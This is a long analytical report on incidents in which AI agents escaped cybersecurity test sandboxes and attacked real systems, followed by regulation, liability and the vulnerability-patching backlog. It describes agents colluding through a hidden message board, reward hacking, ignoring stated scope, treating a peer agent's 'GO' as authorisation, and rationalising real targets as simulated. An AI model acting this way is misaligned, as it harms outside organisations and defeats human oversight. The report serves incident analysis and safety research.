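Security specialists tended to blame the tests. In Axios' *Humans are leaving the door wide open for AI hacking*, Aviv Nahum of Above Security calls the incidents preventable mistakes, and Ram Varadarajan of Acalvio argues that a test environment is itself the vulnerability when safety depends entirely on it. McKerchar, writing for the security company Sophos in *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, takes much the same view and points out that ordinary defences would have stopped the techniques Claude used. Daniel Alabi, an engineering professor at the University of Illinois, faults the oversight. He thinks OpenAI assessed the risk once, at the start, and should have reassessed it as the agents gained new abilities, according to Ramesh (2026) in *When the sandbox won't hold*.

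The argument is strong because the tests had several faults that made the models more likely to go beyond them. Anthropic's instructions wrongly said the models had no internet access, so a model that reached the internet had some reason to think it was fake. The instructions also didn't list the permitted targets. OpenAI's agents shared a login that let them leave each other messages. Many of their tasks had no solution, so the agents could only give up or look for a dishonest way to succeed.

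Anthropic believes that none of its four incidents would have happened if the tests had been cut off from the internet as intended. That is almost certainly right, but internet access explains only how the models could reach real systems, not why they attacked them.

Unclear rules can't explain the attack on Hugging Face either. Wijk and colleagues found that OpenAI's instructions named the one vulnerability each agent could use. In other tests, clear rules have reduced cheating without ending it. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026) tested 22 models on 23 hacking exercises under three sets of instructions. The models cheated in 33.0% of attempts when no rule forbade it, and in 8.5% when the instructions listed forbidden actions and warned that cheating meant failure. Eight models still passed some exercises by cheating, and four cheated more after a warning than before. So unstated limits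 probably account for a large share of this behaviour, but not all of it.

### OpenAI's impossible tasks

OpenAI's figures support the view that impossible tasks drove the attack. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, and before the incident no OpenAI model had answered 198 of them correctly. Those 198 are 22% of the test, but OpenAI found that they made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. The number of impossible tasks may be higher, because OpenAI's scorer accepted a correct flag however the agent had obtained it, and so could have counted an impossible task as solved.

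The agents also rarely gave up. The more reasoning OpenAI allowed an agent to do, the more likely it was to probe its sandbox and join the message board. Persistence is useful in this work, since most attempts to find or exploit a flaw fail. But on an impossible task, a persistent agent runs out of legitimate ideas with most of its budget left.

Many models also kept going because they expected a second check on how they had got their flags, but OpenAI wasn't running one. OpenAI points out that some had found the correct flag days before attacking Hugging Face, so the attack could not have improved their scores.

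### Habits from training

OpenAI describes much of what the agents did as reward hacking, which means getting a good score on a task in a way its designers did not intend. Models can learn this during reinforcement learning, a kind of training that has a model attempt many tasks and strengthens whatever behaviour scores well, including cheating.

OpenAI found that this had happened during training. In one task, an agent had to recreate a software library without seeing the original. It exploited a flaw in the task's set-up to copy the original, and received a high score. In another, an agent had to publish a post showing a particular time, but the website gave it no way to set the time, so it took administrator control of its machine and changed the record. OpenAI searched the records of one training run that contributed to the research model and found that this kind of probing had become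 more common as training went on.

Cooperation between agents developed in a similar way. OpenAI trains its models to work together through an official tool, and believes they extended the habit to settings where they were supposed to work alone. Over the training run, the rate of forbidden communication stayed roughly level, but serious cases, such as sharing data with other agents, rose sharply.

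These findings weaken the defence that the models were only doing what a hacking test required. *What Happened*, by thezvi, stresses that OpenAI's models first set up a message board and shared ways to cheat during training, not during a cybersecurity test. But some of the training tasks were broken. The agent that couldn't set the time on its post had no proper way to do what OpenAI asked, and training then rewarded it for breaking the rules. The models' bad judgement in July was therefore partly a result of flawed training tasks months earlier.

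### What the agents knew

The agents that attacked Hugging Face knew they were exceeding their task. Wijk and colleagues checked samples of 10 to 30 transcripts and found that agents often wrote that the attack was out of scope. They found no case of an agent concluding that the attack was an intended part of the test. One agent acknowledged that attacking outside systems was beyond its task and then wrote, "However task impossible, peers doing it. We should continue."

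Ethical doubts only occasionally changed what agents did. One agent asked the others about emailing the owner of a restricted dataset, and dropped the idea when another objected that this would be manipulating a real person. Both were working from a computer that agents had already broken into. Some agents refused to take part in the attack at all, so the situation did not force every agent to join.

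Other agents overrode their doubts when a message told them to. OpenAI describes one that paused because it thought it should not harm real systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation, though no human had authorised anything. The investigators searched all of their transcripts for agents that considered alerting a person and found between three and six, none of which alerted anyone. Some wrote that reporting wasn't their task or that they had nobody to report to, so an obvious way to report problems might have helped.

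After the incident, OpenAI tested how often a model compromises infrastructure during ExploitGym. The rate could fall more than a hundredfold when the model had ChatGPT's usual standing instructions and surrounding software, which OpenAI had left out of the original test. This supports those who blame the set-up. It also means that the model's restraint depended heavily on those instructions and software.

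### Anthropic changes its mind

On July 30, Anthropic said its incidents were closer to operational failures than to model failures. It said Claude appeared to have attacked real targets because it believed they were part of a simulation. By September, Anthropic had withdrawn that explanation. It now says it should not have made such strong claims about Claude's beliefs based on what Claude wrote.

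Anthropic now attributes the models' behaviour to biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence selectively, in ways that justify what the model is already doing. Recklessness means continuing a task even when this could cause harm. A model can be reckless even when it understands the facts, as when Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that a company was real and attacked it anyway.

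The case for biased reasoning is strongest for Claude Mythos 5, the model that published a harmful package on PyPI. Anthropic showed each result the model had received during the incident to a separate copy of Mythos 5, without the rest of the record. The copies judged that 79% of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly treated new evidence as real only three times, in about 1% of its actions. When security scanners installed its package, it took them for scripted characters in the exercise.

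Some of that difference is reasonable, because only the original had read that there was no internet access. But the original's answers also changed in ways that the instructions can't explain. Anthropic interrupted the record at many points and asked whether the model's actions might affect real systems. Soon after the model decided to publish the package, up to 88% of its answers acknowledged that they might. By the time it published, the figure was close to zero, even though it had seen far more of the real internet.

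### Rerunning the record

Anthropic then used resampling experiments to test what would have made the models stop. In these experiments, researchers take the record of an incident up to a chosen point, change something in it, and have the model continue from there many times. They compare the results with reruns of the unaltered record. If a model attacked only because it thought its target was fake, evidence that the target is real should make it stop.

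The table gives the share of reruns in which each model carried on. The models were at different points in different exercises, so the figures are comparable only within one model.

| Model and starting point | Change to the record | Carried on |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5, about to commit to publishing the package | None | About 45% |
| | Signs that the internet was real | About 45% |
| | A plain statement that the server was on the public internet | 0% |
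| Research model, on recognising a real company | None | 94.5% |
| | A fictional name in place of the company's | 100% |
| | A statement in its own reasoning that the company was real | 0% |
| Opus 4.7, attacking the real company | None | 69% |
| | A record showing that the business was years old | 67% |
| | A notice on the site forbidding access | 23%, mostly just reading |
| | A firm instruction that access was forbidden | 0% |

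Mythos 5's result is the most worrying. With the added signs, it said the target might be real far more often (the share of reruns rose from about 11% to 88%), but it acted outside the exercise just as often. Only the plain statement stopped it from publishing the package by its original route, and in 22% of the reruns with that statement, it looked for a simulated way to publish it.

The research model had seemed to behave best, because it stopped once it recognised a real company's name. In reruns from that moment, it stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time. Anthropic may therefore have been lucky, although a model with a small chance of stopping at each step might still have stopped later. The real test had no explicit way to abandon a broken task without penalty. When researchers added one, the model used it every time, within four steps of finding that its target had disappeared.

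For Opus 4.7, permission mattered much more than whether the target was real. It assumed the company had agreed to take part and rarely questioned this. But when researchers asked who had given permission, it admitted every time that nobody had. It could have prevented the attack by considering that question first.

Reminders worked best when they were recent. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when a message restating the scope of the task was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the same message came three steps earlier. Anthropic suspects a kind of momentum, in which a model's own recent activity outweighs its instructions. It saw the same pattern in Opus 4.7 and the research model. Careful instructions at the start may therefore not be enough to control an agent for 30 hours.

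The experiments have weaknesses. The reruns began partway through, so the model could see its own earlier misconduct and may simply have continued it. In longer reruns, another Claude model made up the replies that outside computers would have sent. AI models also graded most of the results. Anthropic trusts the comparisons more than any single percentage.

### What a model's reasoning can prove

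Most of what is known about these models' motives comes from the reasoning they wrote as they worked. That reasoning is good evidence of what a model had noticed. Opus 4.7, for example, must have been aware of real users when it wrote that it had found them. The reasoning is much weaker evidence of what a model believed, because a model doesn't always write down everything that affects its actions and may write a justification for something it was going to do anyway.

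Mythos 5's answers show that a model's stated beliefs can be unreliable. It admitted possible harm in 13% of ordinary answers, but in 27% when researchers told it that nobody outside would read its answer. When it admitted some chance of harm and researchers asked why it was continuing, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or reduced its activity only 7% of the time. Some of these answers contradict each other, so they can't all be honest reports of one belief. But Anthropic found no sign that the model knew its reasoning was misleading.

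Researchers can also look for a model's beliefs with software that translates its internal activity into words. In 44 of the 234 steps where Mythos 5 described its surroundings as simulated, this software produced descriptions suggesting that the surroundings were real. Its output is sometimes fabricated, so Anthropic treats this result as a weak hint. The model's behaviour in the reruns is better evidence, because it doesn't depend on the model's account of itself.

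Asking a model afterwards whether it cheated doesn't settle the matter either. In AISI's experiments, models called their own cheating wrong less than half the time, and AISI thinks some may have misunderstood the rules. A model's written reasoning can even mislead other AI models. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged about 1% of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the model's claims about a simulation, and about half when researchers removed the reasoning and left only the actions.

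### A simulation of the incidents

Anthropic also built a simulated version of the exercises to see how often different models would misbehave from the beginning. Each model faced a hacking task it could complete only by leaving the permitted area. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action, such as planting malicious code or deceiving a person, in 82% of runs. Two later models did so less often, Claude Opus 5 in 31% of runs and Claude Mythos 5.1 in 33%.

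Rates of harm in simulations may not match those on real networks, because a model in a simulation is right to call it one. In every run where Mythos 5 did something severely harmful, it had described the computers or the people as fake. The two later models, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, also did harm only after saying that they were in a simulation. They might behave better on a real network, or they might mistake it for a simulation, as Mythos 5 did. The simulated rates are also probably too high because an AI model ran the exercise and actively tried to provoke bad behaviour.

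The simulation is a poor guide to which models will cause real incidents. Opus 4.7 did severe harm in 22% of simulated runs, less often than Opus 5 or Mythos 5.1, yet it attacked a real company in four runs. The large gap between Mythos 5 and every other model tested is harder to dismiss, because they all faced the same kind of exercise.

Anthropic found no single cause for that gap, but it found that leaving out certain training exercises likely contributed. These exercises set the model an impossible task and rewarded it only for accepting failure. Anthropic trained one version of Mythos 5 with them and one without. Some weak evidence suggested that the exercises made the model lazy, and staff found the version without them more useful, so Anthropic released that version, a decision it now calls a mistake. In a later experiment, a version trained on more exercises of this kind averaged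 about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, where lower is better, compared with about 4.1 for the released model.

Training may also have taught the model to assume that its surroundings were fake. In about one training episode in 4,000, Mythos 5 excused a reckless or dishonest act by saying that the website was only simulated, which was true in training. Unlike OpenAI, Anthropic did not find that the bad behaviour became more common as training went on.

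### Different models in the same situation

The tests don't fully explain the behaviour, because different models behaved differently in the same test. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 and other Claude models the record of the PyPI incident up to the moment when Mythos 5 committed to its plan. Mythos 5 held back in about 23% of reruns, Mythos 5.1 in about 85%, and Opus 5 in all of them. But no model did best in every case. On the research model's record, Opus 5 almost never held back at the point where the attack on neighbouring machines began.

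Models also differed in independent tests. AISI gave each model 475 runs of its hacking exercises and counted any forbidden shortcut as cheating. The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports rates of 9.1% for Opus 4.7 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Every model cheated sometimes, so something about the exercises probably leads any capable model to cheat. AISI also thinks training makes a substantial difference, according to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

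The differences are much wider in the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security startup Gray Swan launched in December 2026. The tracker measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. Each model attempts 25 scenarios, with five repeats of each variant, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026). In one scenario, an agent that had to free up storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

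OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0%. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) gives Gray Swan's figures for other models: 4.1% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5, 50.9% for SpaceXAI's Grok 4.7, and 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash. Every model faced the same scenarios, so the scenarios alone can't explain this wide range. Two Google models are near opposite ends of it, so the developer's name is a poor guide to how often a model cheats.

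Cawley (2026) reports the argument that small-scale cheating is a warning about what a model will do when more is at stake (*A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*). Anthropic found some experimental support for this using a simplified simulation of the Hugging Face attack. None of the eight ordinary Anthropic models it tested attacked, but a version of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had deliberately trained in ways that encouraged reward hacking attacked in 38% of runs. This suggests that learning to cheat in training can lead to much worse behaviour, though a simulation with deliberately easy exploits can't show how often this happens in real tests.

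### How much each explanation carries

The models' bad judgement was more to blame for the Hugging Face attack than the test was. Impossible tasks gave the agents a motive, and the shared package service let them combine their efforts. But their instructions were clear, many wrote that the attack was out of scope, and a few refused to join it. The bad judgement most likely came from OpenAI's training, so the company is still partly responsible.

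Judgement also matters more in the PyPI incident. Mythos 5 had been told something false about its internet access, which excuses its first steps. That excuse gets weaker after hours of dealing with real email providers and a real software registry, and it can't explain why the model didn't change its behaviour when it saw strong signs that the systems were real. AISI's case looks similar, because the errors in the instructions gave Mythos 5 no reason to invent people and lie about its code.

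Responsibility is more evenly divided for Opus 4.7. The exercise did not specify which systems were off limits, and a clear prohibition stopped the model completely. But when the model deleted an account, it knew that the company and its users were real.

The test was mostly to blame for the research model's break-in, because the model would probably have quit when its target disappeared if the test had given it a way to. The model's reading of the evidence was biased, but it did at least check whether the internet was real. The early version of Opus 4.6 is the easiest to excuse, because the software didn't allow it to quit, though Anthropic hasn't studied that incident as closely as the others. The break-ins by OpenAI's, Meta's and Google's models during Irregular's tests are harder to judge, because none of the three companies has published a comparable analysis of its model's reasoning.

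## What has changed in how such tests are run, and who answers for them?

The Institute for Security and Technology, a think tank, compared the incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and AISI in *What We Knew Would Happen Is Happening* (2026). In every incident, some cyber safeguards were off, nobody was monitoring the agents in real time, and the agents had some route to the internet. OpenAI and Anthropic have since expanded their monitoring and restricted internet access. Anthropic still gives some testers models with reduced safeguards, which makes the other protections more important.

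### Checking the isolation

In *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic admits that it had largely relied on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When Irregular's exercises turned out to have an open connection, nothing else kept Claude off the internet. By default, a cybersecurity test must now run in a sandbox whose only outside connection is to the model itself, and the tester must confirm this before every test. Testers should also let the model look for ways out of the sandbox beforehand, under close supervision and with instructions to stop and report if it succeeds. Colin Shea-Blymyer, a Georgetown University researcher, had suggested a similar check in Michigan Public's *Why did OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI models hack other companies?*

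OpenAI says it had tested its sandbox, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws in the package service attached to it. The company is now building its networks so that breaking one component isn't enough to reach the internet or another internal network. It also uses its own models to attack these barriers and find weak points.

Anthropic's August rules on internet access covered cybersecurity tests. The company cut off live web access for all its internal evaluations after finding that its models had also misused websites during ordinary work, as Southern (2026) reported in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. Open internet access is also no longer standard in AISI's cybersecurity tests, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

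### Putting the limits in writing

Anthropic's new rules require every set of instructions to list the targets, the permitted actions and the off-limits parts of the network. Anthropic also wants testers to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access", because the old wording turned out to be false and an instruction still applies whatever the model finds.

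Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its unreleased models with reduced safeguards to commit to these rules, and resumed outside testing once they were in place. Written limits would probably have helped most with Claude Opus 4.7, which stopped in reruns when told plainly that access was forbidden. They would have helped less at OpenAI, where the agents ignored clear instructions.

### Stopping a run while it is happening

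Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk tests live but mostly reviewed a sample of transcripts afterwards. It now runs a classifier, a program that sorts actions into allowed and forbidden, during its internal cybersecurity tests. If a model tries to break out or unexpectedly gets internet access, the classifier blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic later tested its live monitors on the behaviour seen in its incidents and found that they caught it reliably. That is encouraging, but Anthropic designed the monitors after learning what had gone wrong. A separate monitor that reads transcripts afterwards would have missed the PyPI incident.

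People at OpenAI had received warnings and let the tests continue. The company now requires software to monitor the reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or testing. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can show within 30 minutes of being paged that the alert is false. OpenAI has also written clearer rules about who can stop a run and who can approve restarting it.

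The 30-minute rule may be the most useful of OpenAI's changes because it makes uncertainty a reason to stop a test. Before this rule, staff let the test continue after the June 27 alert and took more than five hours to begin the shutdown on July 19. But the rule applies only to the most severe alerts, and staff who didn't understand the June activity might not have put it in that category.

### Testing what a model does when it is stuck

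Anthropic tells its partners to confirm that each exercise has a solution, since models that can't find one tend to look elsewhere for it. Some broken tasks will still get through, so both companies are also working on how models respond to them. OpenAI is expanding training that rewards models for recognising a broken task, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It is also training models to distrust instructions from agents without the authority to give them.

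Before releasing a model, Anthropic now also tests it on a capture-the-flag exercise that has no permitted solution. Anthropic had never before given a model a cybersecurity exercise that was impossible to complete and gave mixed signs of whether it was real, and its earlier tests gave no warning of misconduct this serious. The new exercise should catch a model that behaves like Mythos 5, but a future model may misbehave in a situation nobody has thought to test.

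Repairing the training tasks has also been difficult. In April, before most of the incidents came to light, Anthropic stopped all changes to its training environments for about a month and found problems in over 10% of them. Anthropic reports that human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed tasks as false alarms, and suspects that the remaining flaws contributed to the incidents. Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers think better security controls alone won't prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. If they are right, this slower work on the models' behaviour matters at least as much as the stronger sandboxes.

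### Realistic tests and safe ones

A real attacker can download tools, search for leaked passwords and deceive people. A test that forbids these methods may make a model look less dangerous than it is. The developer may then release it with weak safeguards, and criminals would discover the mistake. Realism also matters for judging a model's conduct, because the harm a model does in a simulation is a poor guide to what it would do to a real company. The most worrying evidence about Mythos 5 came from the real internet, after Anthropic's own tests had missed the problem.

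Those who favour sealed tests can reply that the people at risk never agreed to take part. They can also point out that even a low rate of incidents leads to break-ins when a company runs so many tests. The three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July came from six of the 141,006 runs it had searched, or about one in 23,500. Many of those runs may have had no internet connection, so the rate among connected runs could be much higher.

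Much of the realism doesn't require the open internet either. ExploitGym places its targets on a virtual computer that the agent can already reach, and testers can copy software packages into a sandbox before a run. Companies could also volunteer as targets for tests of password theft or deception. Testing this way would be slower and more expensive, and OpenAI says its stricter controls have already slowed its research. But those burdens fall on the developer rather than on the strangers an escaped agent could harm.

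Sealed tests seem the right default for measuring what a model can do, but they are less useful for learning how it behaves when it believes the consequences are real. For tests of unreleased models that need the internet, Anthropic says it will work with outside evaluators to determine whether they can reliably detect and stop a model that leaves the permitted area. This condition is sensible but may be hard to meet. Less than six weeks after announcing it, Anthropic disclosed that it had shut off live internet access for its own evaluations because it wasn't yet confident it could control its agents.

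### How long the victims waited

Hugging Face noticed the break-in within days but did not learn whose agents were responsible until July 20, a week after it ended. The organisations in Anthropic's July disclosure waited up to about three months, and the victim of the January break-in waited at least seven.

Nearly all of that delay came from failing to notice the break-ins. Anthropic began contacting the first three organisations within days of identifying the break-ins. A rule requiring developers to tell victims within, say, three days of discovering a break-in would have done little for those organisations, but live monitoring would have helped them much more.

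Anthropic also notified each US government agency whose website its models had misused, and briefed the White House. It has not named these organisations. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) explains that naming them could expose weaknesses in their systems, and that they asked not to be named. These are good reasons, but the public has only the developer's account. Hugging Face published its own account, so readers could compare it with OpenAI's and see where the two differed.

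Such disclosures have no standard form. IST found that their detail varied between incidents and considered AISI's report the most thorough. Alex Stamos of the security company Corridor told Michigan Public that AI companies could investigate incidents together and agree on safety standards before governments impose them.

ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack* reports that Clement Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, asked OpenAI for $100 million worth of computing power to help build cyber defences, and for details of the attack that others in the industry could study. OpenAI published its technical report a month later. It also gave Hugging Face access to its models through a programme for defenders.

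### What independent reviewers could see

OpenAI initially planned for the investigators from METR and Redwood Research to spend two days at its offices. After they raised questions and pointed out gaps in the data, OpenAI invited them back twice and gave them a fuller set of transcripts. They did not see OpenAI's report before it came out. IST stresses that this was a short review of particular questions, not a full search for the root cause.

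The investigators also disclosed a conflict of interest. METR needs good relations with AI companies to do its work, and a harsh report might discourage a developer from inviting outsiders in after the next incident. Wijk and colleagues say this affected some drafting and redaction decisions, but they stand by their conclusions.

METR's agreement with Anthropic is broader and also covers transcripts from other periods. It runs for eight weeks at first, and both sides can agree to extend it. Anthropic's employees may share confidential information with METR, and Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks necessary.

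AISI and Anthropic have each published an analysis of Mythos 5's behaviour in AISI's test. Anthropic calls AISI's analysis independent. AISI is independent of Anthropic, but it designed and ran the test that went wrong, so neither organisation is a neutral judge of the whole incident.

The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR wants outside researchers to lead or review investigations of the worst incidents, and to be able to run the models involved and analyse the training data. Such access would have helped in the Hugging Face case, where the investigators could not query the research model that did most of the damage. METR has documented 44 incidents in which agents from major developers acted against their users' intentions, left their test environments or faked results.

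OpenAI and Anthropic each agreed to METR's review and negotiated its terms. Air-accident investigators, by contrast, don't need an airline's permission to examine a wreck. As long as reviews of AI incidents depend on the developer's consent, a company with something to hide can refuse to be reviewed.

### The European Commission and the research exemption

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models since August 2, whether or not companies cooperate voluntarily. OpenAI and Anthropic had voluntarily handed over documents about the incidents, but the office judged these insufficient and sent formal requests for information, according to a Euronews report that Constantin (2026) summarises in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*. The requests cover outside evaluation, monitoring of how models are used, and security, including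 whether models run in environments they can't break out of.

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) relays a Bloomberg report that the Commission could open formal investigations in December, or that they could be delayed until January. The Commission also wants to know whether the break-ins affected any organisation based in the EU. It can fine a company up to 3% of its yearly sales. Publicly, it says only that it has sent requests and is assessing the replies.

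The main legal obstacle is the Act's exemption for research. Some lawyers argue that the exemption covers the incidents because they happened during testing. People familiar with the Commission's plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

The lawyers' reading is attractive because a developer should be able to study a dangerous model without treating every experiment as a product. But the Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce those models' risks, and much of that assessment consists of tests like these. If the exemption covers a test even after it has damaged an outside company, regulators can do little about some of the most dangerous work a developer does. OpenAI's case may be the harder one to defend because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale when it took part in the attack, although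 the research model that carried out most of the attack was never on sale.

### Demands in the United States

By early August, a House subcommittee on cybersecurity had asked OpenAI for a briefing, and a group of state attorneys general had told the company to preserve its records. IST reports that advocacy groups had asked the White House and Congress for a federal investigation. Members of Congress demanded testimony and stricter oversight, according to an AI-generated summary in the OECD's *AI Agents Escape Containment and Hack External Systems, Prompting Congressional Scrutiny*.

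The attorneys general's demand to keep records may turn out to matter most because it preserves evidence that a court might need later, though it is not an accusation. A briefing gives lawmakers the company's own version of events, which they would need documents or other witnesses to check.

### Who is liable when a test harms a stranger?

Criminal law is hard to apply to these cases. Marcus Hutchins, a security expert, points out in Straight Arrow's *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?* that hacking is a crime only if someone does it knowingly. OpenAI told its agents to attack practice targets, so a prosecutor would struggle to show that anyone at the company knowingly attacked Hugging Face. Many of the agents wrote that the attack was out of scope, but it is far from clear that a court would treat what a model wrote as something its developer knew.

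A civil claim for negligence generally doesn't require intent. The victim has to show that the developer failed to take reasonable care and that this caused a loss. A victim suing OpenAI could point out that staff saw forbidden internet access in May, and that the company resumed testing on July 7, two days after it found that agents had taken over a service on its network. OpenAI could answer that the agents relied on flaws nobody knew about, including some in Hugging Face's systems.

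Anthropic would find that defence harder to use, because its models went through an open connection that a simple check would have found. But Irregular built the exercises, and the two companies had misunderstood each other about internet access. A court would have to decide how to divide the blame between them, and its decision might depend on a contract the victim has never seen.

The known losses have been modest (mostly copied data, replaced passwords and days of repair work), so many victims may decide that a lawsuit isn't worth the cost. If a victim does sue over a later incident, the rules that OpenAI and Anthropic published in August could help its case, because they make it harder for a developer to argue that nobody in the industry knew to check connections or stop a run after a severe alert.

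## Can the people who fix software keep up?

Every flaw a model finds in someone else's software creates work for people. In April 2026, over 99% of the vulnerabilities Claude Mythos Preview had found were still unpatched. A month later, Anthropic wrote that progress in software security was now limited by how quickly people could check, report and repair the flaws AI had found, and no longer by finding them.

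### From candidates to patches

Anthropic publishes a running count of what happens to the flaws its models find in open-source software. The table compares the May figures from eWeek's *Anthropic Mythos Finds 23,019 Vulnerability Candidates as Patching Lags* with Anthropic's latest.

| Stage | May 22, 2026 | November 2, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Candidates | 23,019 | 37,966 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,726 | 6,009 |
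| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Patched by maintainers | 97 | 629 |

By November, Anthropic had sent 3,225 flaws straight to maintainers without an outside check, sometimes because the maintainers had asked for them. Only 1,862 reported flaws had first gone through one of the six security firms. The firms had confirmed over 4,000 more flaws that were not among those 1,862. Other people had already reported some of them, but Anthropic says many have yet to reach maintainers because it and the firms lack the capacity to report them.

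Maintainers had patched about 12% of the reported flaws by November, up from 6% in May. The true share is probably somewhat higher, because some maintainers release fixes without announcing them and Anthropic has to look for them. The number of patches grew more than sixfold in under six months, but about 4,500 reported flaws still had no known fix.

### A two-year queue

When Anthropic launched a new scanning service on October 8, it had over 29,000 candidate vulnerabilities from six months of searching and had reviewed about 6,000 of them, or about 1,000 a month. At that pace, reviewing the remaining 23,000 would take about 23 months if the models found nothing new.

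Between early October and November 2, the models added more than 8,000 candidate vulnerabilities, while reviewers finished only a few hundred. That left 31,590 unreviewed candidates, which would take almost 32 months to review at 1,000 a month.

This calculation is rough, and most of the factors it leaves out would shorten the queue. Some candidates are false alarms, and others are duplicates. In November, Anthropic lowered three of its published totals after discovering that it had reported many flaws more than once. Anthropic could also hire more reviewers or have models do more of the triage. The 3,225 flaws it reported directly no longer need to wait for a firm, although the recipients still have to check them.

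The order of the queue matters more than its length. Reviewers start with the flaws the model rates as most serious, so a candidate that waits two years should be a minor one if the ratings are accurate. The evidence so far suggests that the model overrates severity more often than it underrates it, but reviewers have looked at few of the flaws it rated low, and any serious flaw it underrated would be among those.

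### Microsoft's race to patch

Microsoft has far more money and staff than any open-source project, and it fell behind too. In mid-May, dozens of its engineers and managers met to discuss the flaws Mythos Preview was finding in the company's products. ProPublica saw a recording of the meeting and some internal documents. In April, the model found 90 critical and 141 important flaws in SharePoint, which companies and governments use to store and share documents. It found even more in the first half of May. A manager said engineers were in "a mad dash" to close the gap between finding flaws and fixing them.

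Anthropic had given about 50 Microsoft employees access to the model, and the managers at the meeting assumed that the rest of the world would catch up on May 31. But the SharePoint team planned to work through the critical flaws first, start on the important ones in August, and then turn to about 300 moderate ones. Under that plan, Microsoft would leave hundreds of flaws open for months after its managers expected attackers to be able to find them.

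Outsiders can't tell how well the plan went. Microsoft refused to tell ProPublica how many of the flaws it had fixed since May, and played down the importance of the May 31 date. ProPublica did not establish whether hackers had used any flaw that Mythos Preview found. Microsoft's monthly releases show that it sped up. It released patches for more than 200 flaws in June, which experts called a record, and for more than 600 on July 14.

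Only seven of the flaws patched in July were of low or moderate severity, and hackers were already exploiting one of those seven. Fixing the worst flaws first is the usual practice and makes sense when time is short, but it depends on accurate severity ratings. Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer at the US National Security Agency who now advises Anthropic, told ProPublica that Microsoft may be underestimating minor flaws because a model can chain several of them into a serious attack. Microsoft replied that it has long taken chaining into account.

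The evidence is firmer for a related rating, Microsoft's estimate of how likely attackers are to exploit a flaw. A security researcher quoted by Krebs on Security (2026) pointed out that Mythos Preview had written demonstration exploits for 13 of 14 known flaws that Microsoft had rated as unlikely or less likely to be exploited. The ratings were based on a human attacker with limited time. If a model can do the tedious work, many low-rated flaws should be rated higher, and more flaws need to be fixed urgently.

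Nguyen proposes assigning staff to flaws of every severity. Microsoft could afford to do that, but former employees told ProPublica that it has been reluctant to because patches cost money, while new products bring in revenue. The company denies that it neglects security and says it has invested heavily in people and in AI tools for triage.

### Three times as many recorded vulnerabilities

The rise extends well beyond Microsoft. Epoch AI (2026) counted the high-severity and critical vulnerabilities that 21 large software makers and open-source projects added to the public CVE catalogue, and found about 1,550 in June and 2,500 in July. The monthly record before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview was about 490.

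Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) also counts the records from every organisation that can issue a CVE number. From March to November, the monthly total rose from 5,923 to 17,223, and the number of high-severity and critical vulnerabilities rose from 2,926 to 7,995. The total barely rose from October to November, and the number of serious vulnerabilities fell slightly, but one month is too little to show that the rise has ended.

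Software makers often publish a record of a flaw when they release a fix, so a rise in these figures partly means that they are fixing more flaws. The figures are not a count of unfixed flaws. Each new record makes more work for whoever runs the software, because they have another update to assess and perhaps install.

AI also doesn't explain the whole rise. The monthly total nearly doubled between November 2025 and March 2026, before most companies could use Mythos Preview. Empirical Security's *Looking for the AI vulnerability flood* found that growth in published vulnerabilities was accelerating before AI, and that the numbers from some organisations had held steady or fallen. Epoch AI adds that people may be finding more flaws partly because more people are looking. Reporting habits also affect the total. The Linux project added thousands of records after it gained the right to issue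 its own CVE numbers in 2024. But AI is very likely a large part of the cause, because the later rise is so steep and so closely follows the release of models that can find flaws.

### Better reports, more work

In 2025, the main complaint of open-source maintainers was that AI reports were worthless. People who didn't understand a program would ask a chatbot to find a flaw in it and send the maintainers the output, often hoping for a reward. The lead maintainer of curl called the experience "death by a thousand slops". Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) contrasts that complaint with a 2026 message on a Linux mailing list, as evidence that maintainers now receive high-quality reports. Anthropic has an interest in this comparison, but Empirical Security also notes that open-source projects say the flood of junk has become one of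 real vulnerabilities.

A good report can take more of a maintainer's time than a bad one. Maintainers can close a report once they see that it's nonsense, but if the flaw is real, they have to understand it, write a fix that doesn't break anything, test it and release it. Several maintainers told Anthropic in May that they were badly short of time, and some asked it to send reports more slowly.

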